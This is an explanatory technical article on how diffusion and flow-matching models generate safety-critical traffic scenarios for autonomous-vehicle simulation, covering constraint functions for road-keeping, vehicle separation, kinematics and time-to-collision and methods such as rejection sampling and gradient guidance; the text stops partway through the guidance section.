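# Generating safety-critical traffic scenarios for testing autonomous vehicles: how generative models handle geometric and interaction constraints

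## What a generated traffic test is and why it must be physically possible

Software drives an autonomous vehicle by detecting its surroundings, planning a path and speed, and controlling the steering and brakes. Developers test this software on public roads and, far more cheaply, in simulation. There, the software drives a virtual car, called the *ego vehicle*, around a virtual map among computer-controlled road users, called *agents*. The part of the software that chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed is the *planner*. Generative models, similar to the systems that produce images from text, now generate much of the agents' motion, including dangerous encounters that real cars rarely have.

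### Why developers do not wait for danger on the road

Serious crashes are rare even for a large fleet. The robotaxi company Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles in five US areas through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply roughly 58 such crashes for the human drivers and three for Waymo, which is very roughly one per 90 million Waymo miles. Milder crashes are more common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The news site Smart Cities Dive reports the study's rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities.

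That record makes testing difficult, because years of driving yield only a handful of examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the difficulty to the combination of two facts: safety-critical events are rare, and the driving environment has many dimensions. Speeds, gaps, road shapes and the habits of other drivers can combine in so many ways that most combinations don't appear in a few dozen crashes.

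The field stopped relying on test mileage alone in 2017, according to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Kalra and Paddock had by then calculated that proving the safety of a highly automated car statistically would take an impractical amount of road driving. Developers turned to scenario-based testing, in which they select representative and dangerous situations and run the software through each. The PEGASUS project formalised the method in 2019, and standards such as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) and UN Regulation R157 now build on it.

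### Replayed, hand-written and generated scenarios

A *scene* is the traffic at one instant, and a *scenario* is how it unfolds from scene to scene. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) call a scenario critical when it carries a risk of harm that developers need to examine. A scenario can be critical without ending in a crash, such as when a car cuts in with a metre to spare.

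Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, put the task of producing such scenarios into one line. A scenario x consists of the static surroundings, the starting state of everything that moves, and the behaviour of the moving things over time. A generator with parameters θ draws scenarios from a distribution p(x; θ), and the aim is to

choose θ to maximise the average of g(F(x)), with x drawn from p(x; θ)

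where F is the driving software and g is a measure of risk, such as the collision rate. A poor choice of g, they warn, yields scenarios that are either trivial for the software or too rare to matter. The formula also has no term for whether x could happen at all. If a car that materialises in front of the ego vehicle scores well on g, the maximisation will favour cars that materialise.

The simplest source of scenarios is recorded driving. Developers replay a log in simulation and let the software control the ego vehicle, the one that recorded the log. The replay is realistic as long as the software drives as the original driver did, since everything in the log happened. Once the software does something different, the replay may not be realistic, because the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths. If the ego vehicle brakes where the human did not, the car behind drives into it,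 and the simulation shows a collision that an attentive driver would have prevented.

Engineers can also write scenarios by hand. They usually start from a description in words ("a car cuts in on a motorway"), which Zhang and colleagues call a functional scenario, and turn it into a logical scenario, which gives a range for each quantity, such as a gap of 5 to 30 metres. Picking one value from each range gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. Some teams reconstruct crashes from police reports. Working by hand gives engineers excellent control, but Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, judge it far too tedious to scale. Simple driving rules can fill in the background traffic. One example is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the vehicle ahead. These rules reproduce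 aggregate traffic well enough, but Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find them much weaker at reproducing the variety of individual drivers.

A generated scenario is new motion sampled from a model that has learned from recordings how traffic moves. A model trained only on ordinary driving mostly produces ordinary driving, so researchers usually add danger by making one agent, the *adversary*, create trouble for the ego vehicle. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes such adversarial methods as the dominant approach. Gong and colleagues instead searched real driving logs for sudden cut-ins and hard braking. They found about 500 distinct scenarios, too few to train on alone, and added roughly ten times as many simulated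 ones.

### What goes into a generator and what comes out

Gong and colleagues feed their model a detailed road map and the recent states of every vehicle. Each state holds a position in three dimensions, a heading, a speed, and the length, width and height of the box that encloses the vehicle. Size matters because two points never overlap and two lorries can. The model then outputs an acceleration and a steering command for each vehicle at each time step, and from these the simulator works out where everybody goes. In symbols, the thing to learn is

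p(future states | map, past states)

a distribution, since one past is compatible with many futures. The driver ahead may turn or carry on.

Some generators produce only the opening scene. The model in *Constrained Generative Modeling with Manually Bridged Diffusion Models* (Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes a bird's-eye image of a road and places up to 25 vehicles on it. Seven numbers describe each vehicle's centre, length, width, heading and velocity, so a full scene has 175 numbers. The model has to get all of them right together, because moving one car half a metre can make it overlap another.

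In an open-loop run, the agents follow trajectories fixed at the start, so they cannot respond to each other. In *closed-loop simulation*, every agent, including the ego vehicle, receives the latest situation at each step and acts on it. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cycle. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a dual carriageway, with an adversary slightly ahead in the lane to its left and a third car behind.

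1. The simulator updates every vehicle's position, heading and speed, along with the surroundings each one has to take into account.
2. The planner chooses a future path for the ego vehicle.
3. The generator samples a sequence of accelerations and turning rates for each of the other two cars. Li and colleagues' model takes 10 past frames as context and predicts 32 future ones. The third car's plan is unconstrained, while the adversary's has to lead towards a conflict.
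4. A simple motion model turns the accelerations and turning rates into trajectories, so that no car can jump sideways.
5. All three vehicles carry out only the first action of their plans and throw the rest away. The cycle starts again.

If the planner detects the adversary drifting across and brakes, the next cycle begins with the ego vehicle moving more slowly. The adversary then needs a new plan, and the car behind has to slow down too. Li and colleagues run this replanning cycle twice per simulated second, so a 20-second run contains 40 cycles. A complete run is called a *rollout*.

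### How diffusion models and flow matching produce a sample

Step 3 uses a generative model, and nearly all recent ones belong to two closely related families. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the network learns a score field or a velocity field.

A *diffusion model* learns to undo noise. Engineers take a real sample y, which could be a scene or a whole set of trajectories written out as numbers, add random Gaussian noise of a known strength σ, and train a network D to recover y from the noisy version. With a little noise this is easy. With a lot, the best the network can do is a compromise among all the samples that y might have been. The output D(x; σ) is the *denoised estimate*, the model's current guess at the finished sample. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the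 Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, show how the same network supplies the *score*:

s(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

The score is the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy data. At a point x, it is a vector that points towards more likely samples. A network can learn the score of real traffic even though the true score is unknown. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), Hyvärinen and Dayan showed in 2005 that integration by parts gives an equivalent training objective that needs only the data and the model. Denoising is another way to learn the score.

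To generate something new, the sampler starts from pure noise and lowers σ in steps. One step from σ down to σ′ is

x′ = x + (σ′ − σ) · (x − D(x; σ)) / σ

which moves x part of the way to the denoised estimate, and all the way if σ′ is zero. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise after each step. The score does the steering in both versions, which is why a term added to the score can push a sample away from a wall or another car.

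A toy example shows what happens partway through sampling. A road has two lanes, whose centres lie 1.75 m to either side of the centre line. In the dataset, half the cars drive exactly in the middle of the left lane and half exactly in the middle of the right. Let x be a car's sideways position in metres, and suppose the sampler has x = 0.5 at noise level σ = 2. The ideal denoised estimate is then 0.38 m. Because the car could belong in either lane, the estimate averages the two and puts the car near the centre line, where no car in the data has driven. One step down to σ = 0.5 moves x only slightly, to 0.41, but the estimate jumps to 1.74 m and the score now points strongly towards the right-hand lane. Anyone who checks a half-finished sample against the rules of the road is checking this kind of average, which early in the process can break rules that the finished sample would have kept.

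*Flow matching* gets to the same place by a more direct road. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, start from a random noise sample x₀ and a real sample x₁ and draw a straight line between them:

x(λ) = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₀, for λ from 0 to 1

Along this line the velocity is constant. It equals x₁ − x₀, or equivalently (x₁ − x(λ)) / (1 − λ), the distance still to go divided by the time left. The network v(x, λ) learns to predict that velocity from the point alone, by least squares over many random pairs. Since many lines cross any one point, it ends up with their average, the *velocity field*. Sampling means following the field in small steps:

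x(λ + Δλ) = x(λ) + Δλ · v(x(λ), λ)

Li and colleagues apply this to driving commands. Their x₀ consists of random accelerations and turning rates, and by λ = 1 it has become a plan a driver might follow. Gong and colleagues start from a compressed code for an ordinary scenario instead of noise, and the flow turns it into the code for a dangerous one.

A flow model has a denoised estimate as well. Travelling at the current velocity for all the remaining time leads to

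x̂₁ = x(λ) + (1 − λ) · v(x(λ), λ)

and for the usual Gaussian noise, velocity, score and denoised estimate all convert into each other, as *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) sets out. A method that corrects the denoised estimate can therefore often move from one family to the other with little change. The one reliable trap is the clock: flow matching conventionally puts noise at time 0 and data at time 1, and diffusion papers mostly run the other way.

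Generative models differ in speed. Karras and colleagues cut diffusion sampling to 35 network evaluations per image, which was fast for 2022. At that rate, a traffic model that replans 40 times in a rollout would need 1,400 evaluations, and a test campaign may need many thousands of rollouts. The slowness of step-by-step diffusion sampling is a main reason *RiskFlow* (2026) generates its scenarios in a single step.

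### False failures and false passes

None of this machinery contains a rule that two cars cannot occupy the same space; the network was trained only on examples in which they do not. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 13 m/s, about 47 km/h, on a street beside a fenced car park. In one generated scenario, a stationary car appears 3 m ahead, with its front half embedded in a delivery van. The ego vehicle cannot stop in time, because even with no reaction time and hard braking at 8 m/s², it needs 13² / (2 × 8) ≈ 10.6 m. In another scenario, a car leaves the car park through the fence and over a high kerb without losing speed, and hits the ego vehicle from the side.

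The simulator logs two collisions, and both count as planner failures. These failures are false, because no planner could have avoided the first crash, and avoiding the second would have meant watching for traffic where no traffic can come from. An engineer who trusts these results may well make the car worse, for instance by teaching it to brake for vehicles behind fences.

The generator could also err in the other direction. Trained on ordinary recordings, in which drivers leaving the car park stop at the exit and wait, it could produce drivers who always do so. A planner that never checks the exit would then pass a thousand of these runs. This false pass is the worse of the two errors, because nobody has a reason to look at the replay as they would after a failure.

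Uncorrected models often generate impossible scenes. Naderiparizi and colleagues measured an infraction rate of 23% for a standard diffusion model placing vehicles on roads, where an *infraction* is an overlap or a vehicle off the drivable area. Chauhan and Gilpin (2025), in *VFSI*, tested a more elaborate simulator, SceneDiffuser++, on 200 urban scenarios and found that about half of its trajectories were invalid because vehicles collided, left the road or appeared inside buildings. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they count different things in different tasks, but either rate would be high enough to spoil a test.

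For example, if 230 of 1,000 scenes are invalid, and one in ten of those makes a crash with the ego vehicle unavoidable, the test produces 23 false failures. If the planner fails in 2% of the 770 valid scenes, there are also about 15 true failures. Three in five of the crashes on the engineer's list would then have nothing to do with the planner, and that proportion rises as the planner improves.

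Models break the rules at excessive rates even when every training example obeys them, according to Naderiparizi and colleagues. The problem would disappear with unlimited data and an unlimited network, but a real network has to fill the gaps between its examples, and its training does not confine it to what is allowed. In a queue of traffic, for example, cars stand about a metre apart, so a model that misplaces them by a metre will make some of them overlap.

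Developers can check finished scenes and discard those that fail, as earlier methods usually did. This wastes computation, particularly when the violation occurs late in a long rollout. It also does not prevent false passes, because a scene in which everyone behaves safely satisfies every geometric check.

### Danger, validity and realism

A useful test must be dangerous enough to expose a weak planner, and it must also be valid and realistic. It is valid if vehicles stay on the drivable surface, do not overlap and move as real vehicles can. It is realistic if the agents drive the way people drive. A car reversing slowly down a motorway is valid but unrealistic. A model can also match real traffic closely on average speeds and gaps while one car in a hundred overlaps another by 20 centimetres. The rule against overlap needs an exception for the intended crash, which is itself an overlap between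 two vehicles. An adversary striking the ego vehicle may be the purpose of the test, but the same adversary passing through a parked car on its way there is an infraction.

Making a scenario more dangerous can make it physically invalid, because the shortest path to a collision often goes through a wall. It can also make the scenario less realistic because, as Gong and colleagues point out, real road users are not trying to hit anyone. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes how methods that pursue only adversarial aims can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism can make the adversary less dangerous. Enforcing validity can also reduce realism, since a correction that pushes all the cars too far apart leaves spacing that no real street has.

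Gong and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of how much realism is lost when a model generates more dangerous traffic. On held-out real safety-critical scenarios, their baseline traffic model, which was not specifically designed to create danger, produced near misses in 22.9% of cases, with a displacement error of 5.71 relative to the paths the real vehicles had taken. STRIVE, an older method that searches for motion likely to make the ego vehicle crash, raised the near-miss rate to 30.2% and the error to 7.22. The flow-based model reached 45.8% with an error of 6.51, so it produced more near misses than STRIVE while staying closer to real driving, though not as close as the baseline.

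## Writing road, separation and motion rules as functions a model can use

A generator can follow a rule such as "stay on the road" only after someone has expressed it as a number. A *constraint function* c(x) takes a scene or trajectory x and returns zero if x obeys the rule, or a positive number that grows with the violation if it doesn't. The *feasible set* contains every x for which all the constraint functions are zero. Naderiparizi and colleagues also require the function to be continuous and to have a finite gradient almost everywhere. The gradient ∇c gives the rate at which c changes with each number in x, so a small step along −∇c reduces the violation. A yes-or-no check can score a finished scene, but its gradient is zero on either side of the threshold, so it gives no direction for repairing the scene.

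Most rules start as an inequality g(x) ≤ 0, such as speed minus the speed limit, or an equality h(x) = 0. The usual constraint functions are then

c(x) = max(0, g(x))² and c(x) = h(x)²

OMEGA, the method in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), uses both kinds of penalty. A weighted sum of such terms is zero only if every rule holds. The weights need some care because the terms have different units. Naderiparizi and colleagues weight overlap (in square metres) ten times as heavily as distance off the road (in metres squared).

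### Staying on the road

Let a vehicle have centre p, heading θ, length l and width w. Its four corners are

q = p ± (l/2)(cos θ, sin θ) ± (w/2)(−sin θ, cos θ)

Let d(q) be the distance from a corner q of the car to the drivable area, or zero if the corner is inside it. A strict constraint function sums d(q)² over all four corners. Its gradient at a corner outside the drivable area points directly away from the area, so a step against the gradient moves that corner back by the shortest route. Because the corners depend on the car's heading θ, the same step also turns the car.

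The program first has to determine which side of the road boundary a point is on. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built on recorded driving, gives every road edge a direction and treats the left side as road. *SceneDiffuser* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses the winding number, which counts how many times a boundary runs round a point and is zero for points outside. It penalises the squared distance to the boundary only for outside points. The penalty applies only to vehicles that spend more than 20% of their trajectory on the road, so a car that stays in a private drive throughout incurs none.

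Researchers disagree about how much of a vehicle has to leave the road before it counts as off-road. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), touching a road edge is enough. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test of how simulated traffic reacts to the ego vehicle, checks only the vehicle's centre point. Naderiparizi and colleagues count a car only when all four wheels are off the drivable area, and use the corners to write this as

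c(x) = the smallest of the four values of d(q)²

which is zero as soon as one corner is on the road. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) even uses two definitions in one evaluation. In its open-loop tests, a vehicle is off-road if its footprint, the rectangle it covers on the ground, contains a road-boundary point. In its closed-loop tests, the footprint has to touch a road edge while not lying fully inside the lane area.

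Consider a car 2.0 m wide, parallel to a straight road edge and drifting outwards. It is off-road under the touching rule when its centre is still 1.0 m inside the edge, under the centre-point rule when its centre crosses the edge, and under the four-wheel rule only when its centre is 1.0 m beyond the edge. A car with two wheels on the pavement can therefore be an infraction in one paper and acceptable in another. Naderiparizi and colleagues use a lenient rule and report an off-road rate of 7.3% for their standard diffusion model, and a stricter rule could only have raised it. Their rule is defensible because people do park with two wheels on the pavement, but it makes the figure hard to compare with those in other papers.

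Applying a definition to recorded driving gives some idea of how good the definition is. Under the definitions of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated road users, Jiang and colleagues found an off-road rate of 11.1% and a collision rate of 2.8% in the recordings themselves. These rates are hard to reconcile with *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, which aligns its metrics with the challenge and assumes that human road users have near-zero rates of both. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), recorded driving has an off-road rate of only 0.32% in Waymax, but that figure covers only the ego vehicle, while the challenge also covers other road users, including those pulling into driveways.

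### Keeping two vehicles apart

The most literal measure of a collision is the area that two vehicles share, which Naderiparizi and colleagues use as their constraint function. Take two parallel cars, each 4.5 m long and 2.0 m wide. The second car's centre is dx = 4.0 m further along the road and dy = 1.5 m to the left. The cars share 0.5 m of length and 0.5 m of width, so they overlap by 0.25 m². As long as they overlap in this arrangement, the area is

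A = (4.5 − dx)(2.0 − dy)

and its derivatives with respect to the second car's position are

∂A/∂dx = −(2.0 − dy) = −0.5

∂A/∂dy = −(4.5 − dx) = −0.5

A step against this gradient moves the second car forward and to the left. The first car's gradient is the opposite, so it moves backward and to the right. With a step size of 0.5, each car moves 25 cm lengthwise and 25 cm sideways. Now dx is 4.5 m, dy is 2.0 m, and the cars just touch. Small steps work less well because the gradient shrinks along with the overlap. At a step size of 0.05, each step removes a tenth of the remaining overlap in each direction, so some always remains.

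When the cars are at an angle to each other, the program clips one rectangle against the other and computes the area of the overlapping polygon. If a vehicle moves slightly, the overlap changes only along the parts of its edges that lie inside the other vehicle. Each part contributes its length times a unit vector pointing out of the moving vehicle, and the gradient is the sum of these contributions. In the example, half a metre of the second car's rear and half a metre of its right side lie inside the first car, so the gradient is again (−0.5, −0.5).

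This form also exposes a serious flaw, which is that the gradient with respect to position is zero when one vehicle lies wholly inside another. Suppose a motorcycle 2.0 m long and 0.8 m wide lies inside a lorry 12 m long and 2.5 m wide. All four of the motorcycle's edges are inside the lorry, so the contributions of its front and rear edges cancel, as do those of its left and right edges. None of the lorry's edges are inside the motorcycle, so they contribute nothing. The overlap is 1.6 m², more than six times that of the two cars, but moving either vehicle slightly does not change it. The gradient with respect to the motorcycle's size is not zero, so a generator that chooses lengths and widths, as Naderiparizi and colleagues' model does, could reduce the overlap by shrinking the motorcycle.

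*Signed distance* avoids this. It is the gap between two vehicles when they are apart, and when they overlap it is minus the length of the shortest move that would separate them. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) computes it from the Minkowski difference of the two boxes, which is equivalent to shrinking one vehicle to a point and enlarging the other to compensate. For the two cars, the enlarged rectangle measures 9.0 by 4.0 m. The point lies 4.0 m along and 1.5 m across from the rectangle's centre, half a metre inside the nearest edges, so the signed distance s is −0.5 m. The constraint function is max(0, −s).

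If the motorcycle is 3 m ahead of the lorry's centre and 0.3 m to the left, the shortest way out is 1.35 m further left, and the gradient pushes it that way at full strength. The drawback is that the gradient jumps where two ways out are equally short. The two cars are at such a point, since moving half a metre in either direction would separate them, and the program has to pick one. Signed distance is still the standard test for collisions. *ECoSim* (2026), for example, flags a collision whenever the signed distance falls below zero.

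Circles are cheaper and smoother. In OMEGA, Li and colleagues represent each vehicle by two circles and require, for every pair of circles from different vehicles,

r₁ + r₂ − ‖o₁ − o₂‖ ≤ 0

where o₁ and o₂ are the centres and r₁ and r₂ the radii. The radius is a compromise. Two circles that cover a 4.5 by 2.0 m car completely need a radius of about 1.5 m, and the rule then forbids two such cars from standing side by side with less than a metre between them, as cars in a car park do. Circles of radius 1.0 m fit inside the car but leave its corners bare. In the worked example, the nearest two such circles would have centres 2.12 m apart, so the rule would pass two cars that overlap.

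Chauhan and Gilpin simplify further, using only the distance D between the vehicles' centres. Their penalty is (1/D − 1/2.0)² when D is below 2.0 m, and zero otherwise. The centres in the example are 4.27 m apart, so the penalty is zero. Two cars in single file would have to overlap by 2.5 m before it took effect. The penalty also becomes arbitrarily steep as D approaches zero. An exponential version was smoother, raising their measure of gradient stability from 0.73 to 0.91, while validity fell from 94.2% to 93.8%. These validity figures depend on what the checker counts as a collision, and the penalty function should not also be used as the checker because it ignores the vehicles' corners.

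### Moving as a vehicle can

A trajectory can avoid every obstacle and still be impossible to drive. The *unicycle model* describes a vehicle by its position, heading θ and speed v, and controls it through an acceleration a and a turning rate ω. With a dot for the rate of change,

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω, v̇ = a

The vehicle can only travel in the direction it faces, so it cannot slide sideways into the next lane. It can, however, spin on the spot, because ω may be large while v is zero. The *bicycle model* removes that freedom by replacing the turning rate with

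θ̇ = (v/L) tan δ

where L is the distance between the axles and δ the angle of the front wheels. A stationary car now cannot turn. Dividing by the speed gives the curvature κ, the change of heading per metre travelled.

To check a finished trajectory, Fu and colleagues run the model backwards. From two successive states, Δt apart, they recover

a = (v′ − v) / Δt

κ = (θ′ − θ) / (vΔt + ½aΔt²)

and require |a| ≤ 6 m/s² and |κ| ≤ 0.3 per metre, which corresponds to a turning radius of 3.3 m. They chose these limits by fitting the model to recorded trajectories and rounding up from roughly the largest values they observed.

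A fixed curvature limit is too loose at high speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a curvature of 0.29 passes both checks, although its sideways acceleration, v²κ, would be 29 m/s², about three times gravity and far beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The bicycle model also assumes that the tyres don't slip. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) cites a finding that the model's error becomes very large once sideways acceleration exceeds half the friction coefficient times gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car reaches that threshold at about 13 km/h in the tightest turn Waymax permits. Li and colleagues' evaluation of OMEGA also limits sideways acceleration, yaw rate and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), which would rule out the 29 m/s² turn.

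Recorded driving from real cars also fails these checks at times. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports a kinematic infeasibility rate of 4.33% for recorded driving. In *ReactSim-Bench*, replayed vehicles exceed the curvature limit in 2.51% of time steps and the acceleration limit in 0.16%. Since the cars did make these movements, the most likely cause is noise in the recorded headings. Curvature is the change in heading divided by the distance travelled, so the noise has a larger effect when a car barely moves. *ReactSim-Bench* sets curvature to zero below 0.6 m/s for this reason.

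A generator can satisfy the motion equations in two ways. In OMEGA, the network outputs positions, headings and speeds, and Li and colleagues penalise the difference between each new state and the state the bicycle model predicts from the previous one. Alternatively, the network outputs controls, as in the replanning cycle described earlier, so the trajectory satisfies the equations automatically and only has to stay within the limits. The results in *ReactSim-Bench* are consistent with generating controls being the better method. VBD, a diffusion model that generates controls, broke the acceleration limit in 0.01% of steps, while SMART, which strings together movements from a fixed vocabulary, did so in 9.74%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

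Speed limits can be written the same way. Chauhan and Gilpin penalise max(0, v − 30)², where v is the speed in metres per second. This treats any speed above 108 km/h as a violation, although parts of the German autobahn have no speed limit.

### Lane direction, right of way and time-to-collision

A rule against driving the wrong way compares the vehicle's heading with the direction of its lane:

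c(x) = max(0, |θ − θ_lane| − θ_max)²

after wrapping the difference so that 359° and 1° count as two degrees apart. Li and colleagues find θ_lane by listing the routes a vehicle could follow and taking the nearest point on any of their centrelines. They apply the rule only at higher speeds, since a car reversing out of a parking bay would break it at once. *ReactSim-Bench* is more elaborate. A vehicle counts as driving the wrong way if it is moving faster than 1 m/s, points more than 75° away from the lane direction and loses more than 2 m of progress within a second, and if all this lasts at least half a second.

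Other measures with the same name depend mostly on distance rather than direction. *V-Max* (2025) says Waymax's wrong-way flag tests whether the ego vehicle is more than 3.5 m from the nearest permitted path. For driving into oncoming lanes, it uses a graded score from nuPlan, a standard driving dataset and benchmark: 1 for up to 2 m, 0.5 for between 2 and 6 m, and 0 beyond that. The score is easy to interpret, but it is constant between steps, so it has no useful gradient.

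Right of way is much harder to write down. For a single crossing point, one could require the yielding vehicle to enter at least m seconds after the other has left:

c(x) = max(0, t_leave + m − t_enter)²

The arithmetic is trivial, but which vehicle has to yield depends on signals, signs, local law and sometimes who arrived first. Most evaluations only assign blame after a crash, so they don't penalize an agent that runs a stop sign without causing one. *ReactSim-Bench* ignores a collision if the agent had stopped or the ego vehicle was behind it. Otherwise, it lists the agent as at fault if the ego vehicle had stopped, the agent's front bumper struck the ego vehicle, or the agent was already off the road.

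*Time-to-collision* (TTC) measures how closely two road users interact. It is the time until they would meet if neither changed speed or direction. For one vehicle following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (v_follower − v_leader)

A car doing 15 m/s that is 10 m behind one doing 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of two seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, they never meet and the TTC is infinite, though *ReactSim-Bench* caps it at five seconds. TTC therefore doesn't detect tailgating, such as two cars travelling 2 m apart, both at 30 m/s.

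*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* computes time-to-collision (TTC) only for a vehicle that is following another, so it leaves out cars crossing from the side. Li and colleagues project both vehicles forward at constant velocity and look for the first overlap, so their TTC also covers junctions. A low TTC doesn't make a scene invalid, unlike a bad value for the other quantities here. Li and colleagues found that the ego vehicle's TTC was below three seconds in 2.2% of frames in recorded nuPlan driving, and safety tests are meant to cover such moments.

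### Why rules about pairs are harder

Road, motion and lane-direction rules apply to one vehicle at a time, so 25 vehicles need 25 checks of each rule. Separation and right-of-way rules apply to pairs of vehicles, and 25 vehicles form 300 pairs. With 128 vehicles, the most that SceneDiffuser handles, there are 8,128 pairs.

Constraints on pairs of cars also make the feasible set non-convex, even on a straight road. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The positions available to a single car on a straight road form a convex set, because a car that fits in two places also fits everywhere between them. This fails on bends and roundabouts. A second car in the same lane may be 6 m ahead of the first or 6 m behind, but halfway between these two valid scenes the cars are in the same place. The forbidden positions therefore form a hole in the middle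 of the permitted ones. Three cars in one lane have six possible orders, and they can't get from one order to another without overlapping or changing lanes.

The denoised estimate of a half-finished sample is an average over possible scenes. If one car is ahead of another in some of those scenes and behind it in others, the average can put the two cars on top of each other, even though no finished scene would. A gradient step then separates them in whichever direction is nearer, which may leave them in the wrong order for the traffic situation. Naderiparizi and colleagues also point out that several earlier methods for constraining diffusion models support only convex constraints, which excludes collision avoidance.

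Fixing one overlap can also create another. If a car overlaps the one in front and has a 30 cm gap behind it, moving it back 50 cm pushes it 20 cm into the car behind. In OMEGA's formulation, the positions open to the ego vehicle depend on where the adversary is, and vice versa, so neither has a fixed feasible set.

### Why valid training data is not enough

One obstacle to teaching a model these rules by example is that recorded scenes often break them. Only 71.67% of recorded nuPlan scenes and 89.33% of Waymo scenes pass all of Li and colleagues' checks, mainly because a single failure makes the whole scene fail. In the nuPlan recordings, just 0.38% of agents ever overlap another, but 13.62% of scenes contain an overlap. Filtering the nuPlan data would discard more than a quarter of the scenes, most of them probably crowded.

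Filtering does not solve the problem, because a network with finite data and capacity still has to fill the gaps between its examples, and the training loss does little to prevent it from filling them with invalid scenes. A diffusion network is trained by least squares, so an estimate that puts a parked car 20 cm from its true position adds the same loss whether the error moves the car into empty road or into the car next to it.

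Likelihood also penalizes invalid samples only slightly. If a share ε of a model's samples is invalid and the rest match real traffic perfectly, its average log-likelihood on valid data is only −ln(1 − ε) below that of a perfect model. With ε = 0.23, the infraction rate that Naderiparizi and colleagues measured, the difference is 0.26 for a whole scene. Divided among the 175 numbers that describe 25 vehicles, it is 0.0015 each, which the model's other errors can easily hide. Naderiparizi and colleagues define the proper goal as matching the data *subject to* the model's probability of a valid scene being exactly 1, a condition that ordinary training leaves out.

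They also tested this on a simple two-dimensional problem. They trained a standard diffusion model on 1,000 points from triangles inside the permitted squares of a checkerboard. Every training point was valid, but the model still put quite a few samples on forbidden squares. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, while the squares have abrupt boundaries, and the training data included no points labelled as forbidden.

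Engineers can generate the missing examples, because a checker can label any scene a model produces. *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (2023) did this for both kinds of infraction and trained classifiers on the labels, using either one label per scene or one per vehicle. The checker does not have to be differentiable, because the classifier supplies the gradient.

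## Correcting a scene while it is being generated

An engineer with a trained generator and a set of constraint functions can enforce the constraints without retraining, by changing only how the program draws samples. The engineer can therefore add a new rule the same afternoon. The methods range from discarding scenes that violate the constraints to solving an optimisation problem at every denoising step.

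### Discarding invalid scenes

*Rejection sampling* generates a scene, runs the checker and starts again if the scene fails. If a share ε of the scenes is invalid, each valid one takes 1/(1 − ε) draws on average. At the 23% infraction rate that Naderiparizi and colleagues measured, that is 1.3 draws, which adds little computation. The rule can be a yes-or-no check with no gradient. The surviving scenes also follow the model's own distribution exactly, restricted to the feasible set, which none of the other methods below can guarantee.

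The cost grows quickly when a long rollout has to pass many checks. If a rollout has n checks and each fails independently with probability ε, a complete valid rollout takes

1 / (1 − ε)ⁿ

attempts. With 40 replanning cycles and a 2% failure rate per cycle, that is 2.2 attempts. At 5% it is about 8, and at 23% about 35,000. Redrawing only the cycle that failed brings the last figure down to 52 draws in total, but this doesn't always work. If an earlier cycle has left a car doing 13 m/s with a wall 5 m ahead, every new draw fails too, and the program has to go back and undo choices that looked fine when it made them.

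Redrawing also takes an unpredictable amount of time, which is a problem when other software is waiting for the result. A program can instead draw many samples in parallel and keep a valid one. *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* gives the number of samples needed as log δ / log ε, where δ is the acceptable chance that every sample fails and ε is the infraction rate. If δ is one in a billion, an infraction rate of 50% requires 30 parallel samplers, and a rate of 23% requires 15.

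When Chauhan and Gilpin applied rejection sampling to SceneDiffuser++, validity rose from 50.3% to 85.2% and generation time rose from 82 to 312 milliseconds. Resampling until every scene passed would give 100% validity on the sampler's own check, so their sampler presumably stopped after a few tries.

### Following the gradient of a rule

*Guidance* nudges a half-finished sample along the gradient of an objective. The score s(x; σ) points towards more likely traffic, so

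s(x; σ) − λ∇c(x)

points towards traffic that is likely and also breaks fewer rules. This is the score of a density proportional to p(x)·exp(−λc(x)). Scenes that obey every rule keep their relative probabilities, and the density of any other scene falls exponentially with its violation.

The strength λ is hard to choose. Suppose c is the square of the overlap u (in metres) between two cars in a queue, and that small overlaps and small gaps are equally likely under the model alone. The overlaps that remain after guidance then have a typical size of 1/√(2λ), which is 10 cm for λ = 50 and 1 cm for λ = 5,000. Overlaps become rarer as λ grows, but no finite λ removes them all.

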